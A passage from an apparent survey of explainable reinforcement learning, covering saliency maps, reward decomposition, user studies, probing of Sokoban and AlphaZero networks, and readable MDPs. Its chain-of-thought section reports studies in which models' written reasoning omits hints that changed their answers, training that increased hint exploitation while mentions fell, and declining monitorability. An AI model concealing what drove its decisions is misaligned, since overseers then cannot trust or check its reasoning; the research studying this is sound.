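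The same calculation works on the small ward network, with an average reading in place of a blur. The patient with pressure 80 and lactate 3 has scores of 1.0 for vasopressor, 2.0 for fluids and 1.5 for waiting. If the ward averages are 75 for pressure and 1.5 for lactate, replacing the patient's lactate with the average changes the scores to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, so the saliency of lactate is $\tfrac12(0.6^2+1.6^2+0.6^2)=1.64$. Replacing pressure with its average changes nothing, so the saliency of pressure is 0. Yet the network would have given this patient a vasopressor at a pressure of 60, so a saliency of zero means only that this particular replacement had no effect. The 1.64 also includes a drop of 0.6 common to all three scores, which can't affect which is highest.

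Other researchers hide whole objects instead of patches. When the state is a list of measurements, many use SHAP, a method from game theory that estimates how much each feature contributes to the output, averaged over possible combinations of the other features. All of these methods rank parts of the input, so a doctor can learn from them that lactate mattered but not what the agent expects fluids to achieve.

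### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition gives her some of that. The designer writes the reward as a sum of named parts, $R=\sum_c R_c$, and because expected totals add up, the Q-value splits in the same way:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_c Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

Each $Q^\pi_c$ is the expected amount of reward $c$ from taking action $a$ and then following $\pi$. The agent learns these separately and takes the action with the highest sum.

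Suppose the ward's designer adds two penalties to the reward for survival, one for overloading the patient with fluid and one for each day in bed. For the same patient the Q-values might be:

| | Survival | Fluid overload | Days in bed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids | 0.76 | −0.09 | −0.10 | 0.57 |
| Waiting | 0.62 | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.49 |
| Difference | +0.14 | −0.08 | +0.02 | +0.08 |

Saulières describes two ways to present such figures. A reward difference explanation shows the whole bottom row. A minimal sufficient explanation is shorter and would leave out the days in bed, because the gain in survival alone outweighs the overload.

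The parts have to describe the same policy. If the agent learned the survival figure assuming it would later pursue only survival, and the overload figure assuming it would later avoid only overload, the figures would describe different futures and their sum would mean little. Reward decomposition also doesn't fit neatly among explanations made after training, because the designer normally builds the split into the training. An engineer could estimate the parts for a finished policy by recording the rewards it receives, but the estimates might not add up to the network's own Q-value.

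The table makes the agent's trade-off plain, which a saliency map can't do. It contains nothing about why fluids should raise survival by 0.14.

### Causal and counterfactual explanations

Some researchers fill that gap with a causal model. Saulières describes one type, the action influence model, a diagram with arrows from actions and features to the features they affect, and from there to rewarded outcomes. On the ward, arrows might run from fluids to blood volume, then to the tissues' oxygen supply, to lactate and to survival. The method explains why the agent gave fluids by following the arrows from that action to the reward, and why it didn't wait by comparing that path with the one that starts from waiting. Madumal and colleagues drew their diagrams by hand, while Yu and colleagues learned one for a simulated lunar lander from the agent's interactions.

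However, a causal model of this kind describes the patient's body, and the ward network, which compares scores, may contain nothing like it. The chain through blood volume and oxygen may correctly explain why fluids are a good choice without being the reason the network chose them. An agent that had learned to give fluids for a bad reason would get the same plausible explanation.

A counterfactual explanation describes the network's behavior more directly. It explains why the agent chose $a$ and not $a'$ by giving a state, as close as possible to the present one, in which the agent would have chosen $a'$. For the ward patient, the explanation is that the agent would have waited if lactate had been 2 instead of 3. Anyone can check this by feeding those numbers into the network.

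Counterfactuals are harder to produce for images, because most small changes to a screen's pixels create something that could never occur in the game. Olson and colleagues, whose method Saulières explains, train an encoder to remove from the image whatever bears on the choice of action, while a second network is trained to predict the agent's action probabilities from what is left. A generator learns to rebuild the image from the stripped version and the agent's action probabilities. Given probabilities that favour the action the person asked about, it produces an altered image. The result isn't always convincing. When the method was used to generate a Ms. Pac-Man screen on which the agent would move left instead of right, Ms. Pac-Man was missing from the image. A later method by Huber and colleagues kept her at least partly visible. Even a realistic screen may be unreachable from the current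 position, so Gajcin and Dusparic have proposed searching for a counterfactual state together with a sequence of actions that leads to it.

### Summaries and surrogate trees

A person who wants to know the whole policy could watch the agent for hours, but most of what it does is routine. HIGHLIGHTS, a method by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, picks out the moments worth watching by the gap between the best and the worst Q-value:

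$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Under the ward's original reward, fluids are worth 0.76 to the patient with high lactate and waiting is worth 0.62. If a vasopressor is worth 0.55, the gap between the best and worst actions is 0.21. For a recovering patient, all three actions might be worth between 0.93 and 0.95, a gap of only 0.02, so the summary includes the first patient but not the second. The method shows each chosen state in a short clip with the steps before and after it, and a variant also selects clips to differ from one another.

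The gap is calculated from the agent's own estimates. If the agent wrongly rates all treatments as equally good for some group of patients, the gap is small and the summary leaves out the cases a designer most needs to see. A single absurd action can also make the gap large in a state where the sensible actions are equally good.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes StateMask, a method that looks for important moments by interfering with the agent. A second network learns at which steps it can replace the agent's action with a random one while reducing the final reward as little as possible. The steps where it keeps the agent's action are the critical ones. This method depends less on the agent's own estimates because it uses the reward actually received, but it requires further interaction with the environment, which on a hospital ward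 would mean giving patients random treatments.

A surrogate tree covers every state, including the uninteresting ones. An algorithm fits the tree to a record of the network's decisions by finding the yes-or-no test that best separates the actions, then repeating this within each branch until the tree reaches a size limit. Decision trees are the most common form of surrogate in Saulières's survey, accounting for 17 of 34 works. Besides dealing with imperfect fidelity, the engineer has to choose the tree's size, since a tree that captures the exceptions may be too big to read. A method called LIME avoids this choice by fitting a simple linear model around a single state, but that model doesn't explain decisions in states further away.

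### Testing conclusions drawn from saliency maps

Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to form theories about strong agents. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The maps showed that, while the agent lined up the shot, its choice depended almost entirely on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine that worked because the opponent was fully predictable.

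The theory may well be right, but the map alone doesn't establish it. The agent has a memory, and the method blurs only the latest frame, so the agent could be tracking the ball from earlier frames and barely need the current one. Varying the opponent's moves would test the theory directly.

Few researchers ran such tests. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims tried to explain what the agent had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

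Atrey and colleagues then ran the missing kind of test on a well-known example from the game Breakout. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, the highlighted region should move with the tunnel.

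Blurring pixels can't test this, because the tunnel stays where it is. Atrey and colleagues used a version of the game that lets an experimenter set the positions of the bricks, ball and paddle directly, so every altered screen was a legitimate game position. They shifted the bricks sideways. They also mirrored the bricks, sometimes together with the ball and paddle. The bright region did not appear at the tunnel's new position. Either the agent had not learned about tunnels in general, or saliency is a poor sign of what it had learned, and either possibility undermines the original inference. A narrower claim could still be true, for instance that the agent responds to a tunnel on the side where it usually digs. Atrey and colleagues recommend treating the maps as a source of hypotheses, which is also the fairest way to interpret the Pong result.

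Saliency maps can still help people find a fault tied to a particular part of the screen, though an agent's goal has no such location. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on screens with an extra strip of pixels at the top that revealed an expert player's most likely move. An agent that relies on the strip earns its reward for the wrong reason, and the map highlights the strip. According to Cheng and colleagues, 31 students at Oregon State University took part in a survey on the method, and Greydanus and colleagues report that the maps improved non-experts' ability to reason about the agents.

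### A test of whether people can identify the goal

Most methods have never had even a user study of that size. Saulières found 55 user studies in 238 papers, and an earlier count by Milani and colleagues found 16 in 74, nearly the same proportion. Saulières also found that only 55 of the 238 papers compared their method with another one. Designers have therefore had little evidence for choosing which kind of explanation to use.

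*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared four explanation methods by asking people to identify an agent's goal, which was known from its training. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One agent earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and then the ghosts that the pills make vulnerable, and another for staying alive. The last lost points for every moment it survived, so its goal was to die quickly. For each question, participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, then chose which of the four goals that agent was pursuing. The 100 participants, recruited online, each answered four questions per method, for a total of 400 answers per method. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

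| Method | What participants saw | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | a video of the agent acting from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| TRD Summarisation | text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Optimal Action Description | a sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
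| SARFA | a saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With 400 answers, chance alone moves such a percentage by about two points either way, and somewhat more if each person's answers resemble one another, so the last two results are hard to tell from guessing. The reward forecast did better overall, but largely because of one goal. Only the agent whose goal was to die had a forecast of negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus sign, and 50.5% of their answers for that goal were correct. Their accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%. Only the video beat chance on every goal, but its accuracy ranged from 69.3% for pills and ghosts down to 40.5% for dots. With the video, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four questions right, compared with fewer than ten for each of the other methods and about five expected from guessing.

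The saliency maps misled participants. For each of the four goals, the answer they chose most often was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that people have their own ideas about which parts of the screen matter for a goal, and that the network relies on different parts.

Participants also judged their own understanding badly. They rated the video and the one-sentence description almost equally, although one led to nearly twice as many correct answers as the other. They gave the lowest rating to the reward forecast, which came second in accuracy. They said they were confident or very confident in 188 of the 400 answers based on saliency maps, but about 24% of those 188 answers were right. With the one-sentence description, very confident answers were right less often than neutral ones. Accuracy generally rose with confidence only for the video. Towers and colleagues report that two earlier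 studies also found poor performance alongside high confidence on different tasks. Participants in the study by Septon and colleagues had to choose the better of two agents, and those in the study by Huber and colleagues had to name the rewards an agent prioritized most.

This is strong evidence against judging an explanation by asking people whether they understood it, but weaker evidence for ranking the methods. Towers and colleagues concede that some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, that four questions per method are few, that the survey had no attention checks, and that the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly. Towers also helped to develop the two most successful methods. The question favoured those methods, because a goal becomes clear over time, while a saliency map and a description of the next action concern a single moment. People might do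 better with a saliency map if asked which object on the screen the agent was responding to.

The method that worked best is a video of the agent playing, which is a more awkward point for the field. The study had no group that watched only ordinary recordings, so we can't tell whether carefully choosing a similar moment helped. If ordinary recordings worked as well, the lesson for the hospital would be to show doctors what the agent did with similar patients, without explaining how the network works.

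### Proposals for better tests

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) want researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation. They list tasks with checkable answers, such as predicting the agent's next action, identifying its overall goal or next sub-goal, or saying what would have to change for it to act differently. When people work alongside an agent, researchers can measure how well the team does, as Puri and colleagues did by testing how well people solved chess puzzles with the help of an explanation.

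Each task has a weakness. Predicting the next action is easy to set up, but an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, and someone can predict many of them without understanding their purpose. Identifying the goal requires training several agents with different rewards. Identifying a sub-goal requires a correct answer to check against, and there is no agreed way to establish an agent's true sub-goal. None of these tasks can fairly test an explanation that contains the answer. For example, questions about counterfactuals can't be used to compare a counterfactual explanation with other kinds.

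Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a comparison group that gets no explanation, or only a plain description of the next action. The Ms. Pac-Man study included such a description as one of its four methods, and the saliency map scored below it. Gyevnar and Towers would keep self-reports for finding out whether people would use a method and whether their confidence matches their accuracy.

Other researchers distrust tests on people. *XRL-Bench* (2024) argues that people favour simple explanations, so relying heavily on their judgement may reward persuasiveness. It presents automatic measures of fidelity and stability instead. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual test of fidelity. Researchers remove or disturb whatever the explanation marks as critical and check that the agent's performance drops, then do the same with the rest and check that performance hardly changes.

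The results on self-rated understanding support the worry that explanations can persuade people without informing them. Studies with people are still useful, because a persuasive but empty explanation won't help them answer questions that have a right answer. Automatic measures can't replace these questions. An explanation could identify exactly the pixels the network depends on and pass every test of fidelity, yet still lead most people to infer the wrong goal. The hospital needs an explanation that is true of the network and that doctors interpret correctly, so it has to test for each separately.

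### Explaining a recurring behaviour

In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) argue that many methods explain the wrong thing. They imagine a music service that plays the same song in response to 10% of all requests. Explaining why it played the song on one occasion would be useless, since there is nothing wrong with the song. An account of the whole policy would make the fault hard to find among everything the service does well. The engineers need an explanation of why the service plays that song so often.

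Rachum and colleagues define a behaviour measure as any function $m$ that takes a policy and returns a number, with a higher number for a stronger habit. For a self-driving car that follows too closely, they suggest

$$m(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D_{\text{close}}}\big[1-\pi(\text{slower}\mid o)\big]$$

where $D_{\text{close}}$ is a fixed collection of observations in which another car is just ahead. The measure is the average probability that the agent does anything other than slow down. "Why does the car tailgate?" then becomes "why is $m(\pi)$ high?", and several existing methods could take that number as their target. One of them traces an agent's overall performance back to individual training experiences, and could instead trace the tailgating to the experiences that encouraged it. Another finds the smallest change to a policy that would bring its return to a chosen level, and could look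 for the smallest change that would stop the tailgating.

So far, Rachum and colleagues have proposed the adapted methods but have not built any of them or tested them on people. They did define a measure of dangerous manoeuvres in a driving simulator, based on six hand-picked situations, and tracked it through training. They also acknowledge that choosing the observations is difficult. For example, a measure of overtaking that uses situations 20 metres behind another car would miss an agent that prefers to pull out at 10 metres.

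The patient whose pressure keeps falling and recovering illustrates another limit. If an engineer measured how likely the agent is to give a vasopressor at a pressure of 60 and to wait at 75, both probabilities would be 1. They would also be 1 on a ward where a single dose cured everyone and the cycle never occurred. Rachum and colleagues deliberately leave the consequences of actions out of their measures, which makes $m$ quick to compute and lets them calculate how it changes with each weight in the network. Explaining a habit that arises from the policy and the patient's body together therefore also requires a description of how the body responds.

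## Studying the internals and the written reasoning of trained agents

Most of the explanations described so far come from comparing a network's inputs with its outputs. Researchers can also look inside the network to work out what its parts compute, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Like fitting a surrogate tree, this approach starts from a trained, opaque network, but its goal is to describe the calculation that actually produces the action. This makes it hard to place in the usual division between readable policies and explanations made after training. Language models that write out their reasoning are also hard to place, because the agent produces the account itself before it acts.

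### Probing and intervention

A network's activations are the numbers its units produce for a particular input, such as $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the ward network. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand what an activation stands for, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts something they already have a name for. A linear probe computes a score $w_k \cdot g$ for each possible answer $k$ and picks the answer with the highest score. Here $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights. Researchers keep the probe this simple so that it can do little computation of its own.

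On the ward, a probe could learn to tell from $h_1$ whether a patient's pressure is below 65. It could also predict low urine output better than chance, even though the network never receives that measurement, because low urine output often accompanies low pressure. So a successful probe shows that the activations carry some information, but the network may not use it.

To find out, researchers change the activations and see whether the action changes. Take a patient with pressure 80 and lactate 1. Both hidden units are 0, the scores are 0.4 for vasopressor, 0.4 for fluids and 0.9 for waiting, and the agent waits. If the engineer sets $h_2$ to 1 by hand, the scores become 1.0, 2.0 and 1.5, and the agent gives fluids to a patient whose lactate is normal. That is what should happen if $h_2$ is the network's sign for high lactate. Where a concept is spread over many activations, she can add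 the probe's weights for the answer she wants:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

She should also try random weights of similar size, since any large disturbance might change what the agent does.

### A plan inside a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game without a built-in model of how the board changes. Agents of this type solve more puzzles when they get extra time before the first move. This suggests planning, but elaborate rules of thumb could also explain it. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result.

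The network has three layers. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board and updates them three times before each move. The researchers trained probes to predict, from one square's 32 numbers, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Other probes predicted from which direction the agent itself would next step onto the square. Both kinds of probe did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which allowed fifteen more updates, the probes predicted its later actions more accurately.

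The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, it took the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the level by the long walking route in 90% to 99% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% when the researchers used random weights. It solved the level by the long box route in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% with random weights.

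This is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, because it is mostly examples where the arrows first follow a blocked route and then switch to another. The researchers also knew where to look, because the network's activations form a grid that matches the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a small Pac-Man game and in a Sokoban network with a different architecture, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

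Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another network of the same design without using probes. They inspected all 96 of its channels. A channel is one of the 32 numbers a layer holds for each square, taken across the whole board. They labelled 59 of the channels "path channels". If a path channel for "right" is strongly active at a square, a box or the agent will move right from there. To check this, they erased what the path channels carried over from the previous step, and the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the gap, because doing the same to a random 37 of them still reduced it by 41.3%.

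Taufeeque and colleagues also tested how often they could make the agent take a different action of their choosing. For box movements, they succeeded 86.3% of the time by editing the channels and 82.5% with the corresponding probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

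Once the researchers knew where the plan was, they could study the weights that build it. Small blocks of weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the path until the dead end disappears. If two routes compete, the more active one suppresses the other. Because this account describes the weights, it should also hold on boards the researchers never examined, and they used it to make a prediction. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level.

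They also found that the path channels don't track length at all. Nobody could have learned this from the reward, which drops by 0.1 with each step and so might lead one to expect the network to rate long paths lower. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path is the first to link box and target, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. Saying that the agent prefers short routes because steps are penalized would therefore explain why training favoured the habit but misdescribe how the agent decides.

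Taufeeque and colleagues call their reverse-engineering partial. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and the 10.5% loss shows that something outside the path channels also matters. A person could not use their description to work out the agent's next move by hand in reasonable time. But other researchers can try to refute their account of the mechanism, and its main features also appeared in four separately trained networks.

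### Chess concepts without names

The Sokoban researchers knew what a plan would look like before they searched for one. An agent that plays better than any human may rely on ideas that nobody has a word for, and researchers can't use a probe to search for those.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that humans lack. AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations, so the researchers could compare a line of play it preferred with one it rejected. They looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that satisfies

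$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ are the activations along the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ those along the rejected one. They also required $v$ to use as few activations as possible. The idea is that AlphaZero chose the first line because it contains more of some concept, and $v$ represents that concept. (For a plan that avoids something, the inequality is reversed.)

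Most directions found this way are useless, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions typical of each direction's concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's own games did not represent them better than human games did.

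Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve puzzles drawn from three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles from the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the lines and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

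In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and planned to retreat it to the natural square afterwards. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so White can soundly sacrifice the queen several moves later.

The result is encouraging, but no comparison group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than learning a specific concept. It is also unclear how much the new concepts influence AlphaZero's play. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the researchers strengthened concept directions inside the network, and it solved more puzzles on the matching theme. Humans had already labelled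 those strategic themes, so the experiment is better evidence for the method than for any particular new concept.

The largest gap is that nobody can say exactly what the concepts are. The method produces a list of numbers and a set of example positions, but no written description. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, and warn that their wording may not capture it. A grandmaster can apparently learn to use such a concept from examples without being able to define it. That would satisfy a chess player, but a regulator who had to approve the ward agent would want the definition.

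### Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts

Many language models now write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer or act. Developers train them to do this by reinforcement learning. For such an agent, the probability of writing the text $c$ and then taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\pi(c, a \mid s) = \pi(c \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s, c)$$

The last factor is why the text can be regarded as part of the policy. The network reads what it has written before it chooses an action, so the text can serve as working memory, much as the Sokoban network's activations do. But $\pi(a \mid s, c)$ might be nearly the same whatever $c$ contains, in which case the agent would have done the same thing with any other text.

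Researchers can test whether written reasoning affects a model's answer by altering the text, just as they alter activations. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes. The effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work in which corrupting a step had no effect on the answer if the step came more than 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and other work in which models settled on an answer before writing any reasoning. So a chain of thought can be part of the policy on one task and have no effect on the answer on another, or its role can change partway through the chain.

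A model's written reasoning can contribute to its decision without reporting everything that influenced it. Suppose a language model advises the ward, and a patient's notes mention that the consultant favours fluids. The model writes a paragraph about lactate and recommends fluids, but it would have recommended waiting if the notes had not included the consultant's opinion. The paragraph may be medically correct, and writing it may even have helped to produce the recommendation, but a doctor who reads it won't learn that the consultant's opinion changed the recommendation.

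Young gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models, and a model's family and training method predicted it better than its size did. Young reports that Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the open model DeepSeek-R1.

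These percentages are less certain than they look because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The test also covers only one planted influence at a time, so a model could mention the hint and leave out everything else that mattered. The results come from single answers to exam questions, so they give little idea of how well a chain of thought would account for a long series of actions.

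A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a doctor who saw only the recommendation would usually miss the hint's influence. Young suspects that models recognise the hint and suppress it in the answer. But part of the gap may arise because people asking exam questions expect an answer to explain why it is correct rather than how the model reached it.

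Reinforcement learning could make the problem worse, because a reward for correct answers does not encourage a model to describe accurately how it reached them. Young cites work by Chen and colleagues in which training led a model to exploit hints more often, yet the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a separate result in which rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. Developers can also train directly for consistent reasoning, and Young cites work in which this narrowed the gap.

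An agent's written reasoning may still be useful when it is incomplete. Monitorability, which differs from faithfulness, is the degree to which an observer can detect important behaviour from the reasoning text. If the ward agent's reasoning always mentioned an unsafe dose before the agent ordered one, a nurse could catch the error even if the rest of the text were invented. Young says that Baker and colleagues defend chain-of-thought monitoring on these grounds.

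However, monitorability can decline from one model to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo reported that the model's safety documentation calls the decrease "substantial", and noted that OpenAI researchers had co-authored a paper the year before that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways of auditing a model beyond reading its chain of thought. OpenAI also judged Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, so an agent can apparently behave better while becoming harder to monitor.

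A policy written as a two-test tree stays readable for as long as the hospital uses it. The link between a model's chain of thought and its choices, however, is a by-product of training, and someone has to measure it again for every new model.

A network's design also affects how much of its reasoning people can read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a "looped" architecture, which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next piece of text. Safety experts told Fortune that this didn't necessarily make Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps at all. The Sokoban agent already builds its whole plan through repeated internal updates and writes nothing down. If language models moved more of their reasoning inside, researchers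 would have to study it with probes and interventions instead of reading it, on networks vastly larger than one with 96 channels.

### How the definitions sort these cases

The definitions discussed earlier weren't written with these cases in mind, so applying them takes some guesswork. Lipton's transparency concerns how a model works, whether a designer put the meaning there or an engineer found it later. The Sokoban network would count as partly decomposable, because 75 of its 96 channels have been labelled. AlphaZero's new concepts would hardly count, because a person can't grasp a part whose meaning nobody can state. Lipton would probably class a chain of thought as post-hoc interpretability, along with other verbal explanations, even though it comes before the action.

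Glanois and colleagues would call the Sokoban and AlphaZero studies explainability, because in both an outsider applies a procedure to a finished network. A chain of thought needs no outside procedure but leaves the network as hard to read as before, so neither of their terms, interpretability and explainability, fits it well. Kohler and colleagues would presumably class all three as post-hoc, because people can't read any of these agents' policies directly. Puiutta and Veith's "second, simpler model" would cover a probe but not the direct reading of channels, and a lay person could not predict the Sokoban agent's moves from either the probe or the channels.

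Rudin would still call all these agents black boxes. She objects that an explanation may rely on different features from the model, which applies to the paragraph about lactate that omits the consultant. Her objection doesn't apply to the path channels, because they describe what the network computes, and she would reserve the word "explanation" for that kind of account. Erasmus and colleagues would say that the Sokoban network's weights already explain its moves and that the path channels interpret this explanation, which is close to how the researchers describe their own work. Erasmus and colleagues would count a chain of thought as an interpretation only where it restates the computation that produced the answer.

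Räz's scheme fits these cases most easily, since it requires only identifying which part of a system people want to explain and which part they use to explain it. In the Sokoban study, people use a network's channels and weights to explain its moves. With a chain of thought, they use one part of a model's output to explain another. The Sokoban network, AlphaZero and the language models all fail the stricter requirement that an interpretable policy must both choose the actions and be readable, because the final step in choosing each action is still a calculation that nobody can follow by reading it.

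## States, transition models and rewards that a person can read

An agent that plays the video game Pong usually receives the last four frames of the screen as grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. Even a decision tree with only two tests on those numbers would be opaque, because nobody could tell what a test on the 3,217th number has to do with the ball. For this reason, Kohler and colleagues called in their workshop paper for algorithms that learn readable MDPs as well as readable policies.

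The states of an MDP can be anything, including lists of blood readings or of objects with their positions. To be useful, a state description must use terms that mean something to the reader and include everything that affects the next state and the reward. In Pong, the positions of the ball and the two paddles are easy to read, but they don't show whether the ball is moving left or right, so an agent that received only those positions would face a partially observable problem. Adding the ball's previous position would largely fix this. Somebody also has to write the description down or build a program that extracts it from the screen, and most of the difficulties arise at this step.

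### Variables, relations and objects

A factored MDP describes a state as a list of variables, $s = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and gives each variable a small transition rule of its own:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P\big(x_i' \mid \mathrm{pa}_i(s), a\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_i(s)$ stands for the values of the few variables, called parents, that directly affect $x_i$. Researchers draw these rules as a dynamic Bayesian network, with the current step's variables in one column, the next step's in another, and an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects.

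On the ward, the rule for lactate might be that a high level returns to normal within four hours with probability 0.8 after fluids and 0.5 after waiting. A doctor who reads this rule alongside the two-test tree can see much of why fluids are worth more than waiting, which the tree alone doesn't explain.

Factoring also saves a lot of space. Twenty yes-or-no variables produce about a million states, and a full table of transition probabilities for one action would have about a trillion entries. If each variable has three parents, the factored version needs 160 numbers per action. A designer normally chooses the variables and often the arrows, while a program can estimate the probabilities from records. Leaving out an arrow is a medical claim that one variable does not directly affect another. The liver clears lactate from the blood, so a model with no arrow from liver function to lactate will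 be wrong about patients with liver failure.

The list of variables in a factored MDP is fixed, so a ward that admits another patient needs a new model. A relational MDP avoids this by stating its rules for classes of objects, such as patients and rooms. It also defines attributes for each class and relations between objects. One rule might be that a patient who shares a room with an infected patient becomes infected by the next day with probability 0.1. The same rule applies to any number of patients, and for any particular ward the model expands into a factored MDP with one infection variable per patient.

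The designer has to supply the classes, attributes and relations. According to Glanois and colleagues, the designer also supplies the transition and reward models in the original formulation, and the relations never change. It therefore can't describe Blocks World, a standard puzzle in which the agent changes which block is on which by restacking them. Relational reinforcement learning extends the idea to agents that learn policies or Q-values over such descriptions, though Glanois and colleagues observe that much of this work still assumes a known model of the environment.

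An object-oriented MDP has similar states but describes change with conditions and effects. In a grid world, one rule could be that moving right raises the agent's horizontal coordinate by 1 unless a wall touches it on the right. The designer provides the classes, the attributes and relations such as "touches", and the agent learns which conditions produce which effects. Because the rule mentions no particular square, the agent needs to learn it only once. Glanois and colleagues note that this formalism assumes deterministic transitions, so it could not express the 80% chance that fluids lower lactate.

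A person can read all three formalisms, and Glanois and colleagues expect the explicit structure to help agents transfer what they learn to related problems. Their main criticism is that people have to design the symbols by hand, which makes the approach inflexible when the task changes and poorly suited to noisy, real environments.

### Goals with stages and facts out of sight

A reward can be as hard to understand as a state, especially when it depends on what happened earlier. A reward machine writes such a goal as a small diagram. It has a finite set of machine states $U$, a starting point $u_0$, a rule $\delta$ for moving between machine states and a rule $\rho$ that sets the reward. After each step, a labelling function $L$ lists the events of interest that have just occurred, and then

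$$u_{t+1} = \delta\big(u_t, L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big), \qquad r_t = \rho\big(u_t, L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big)$$

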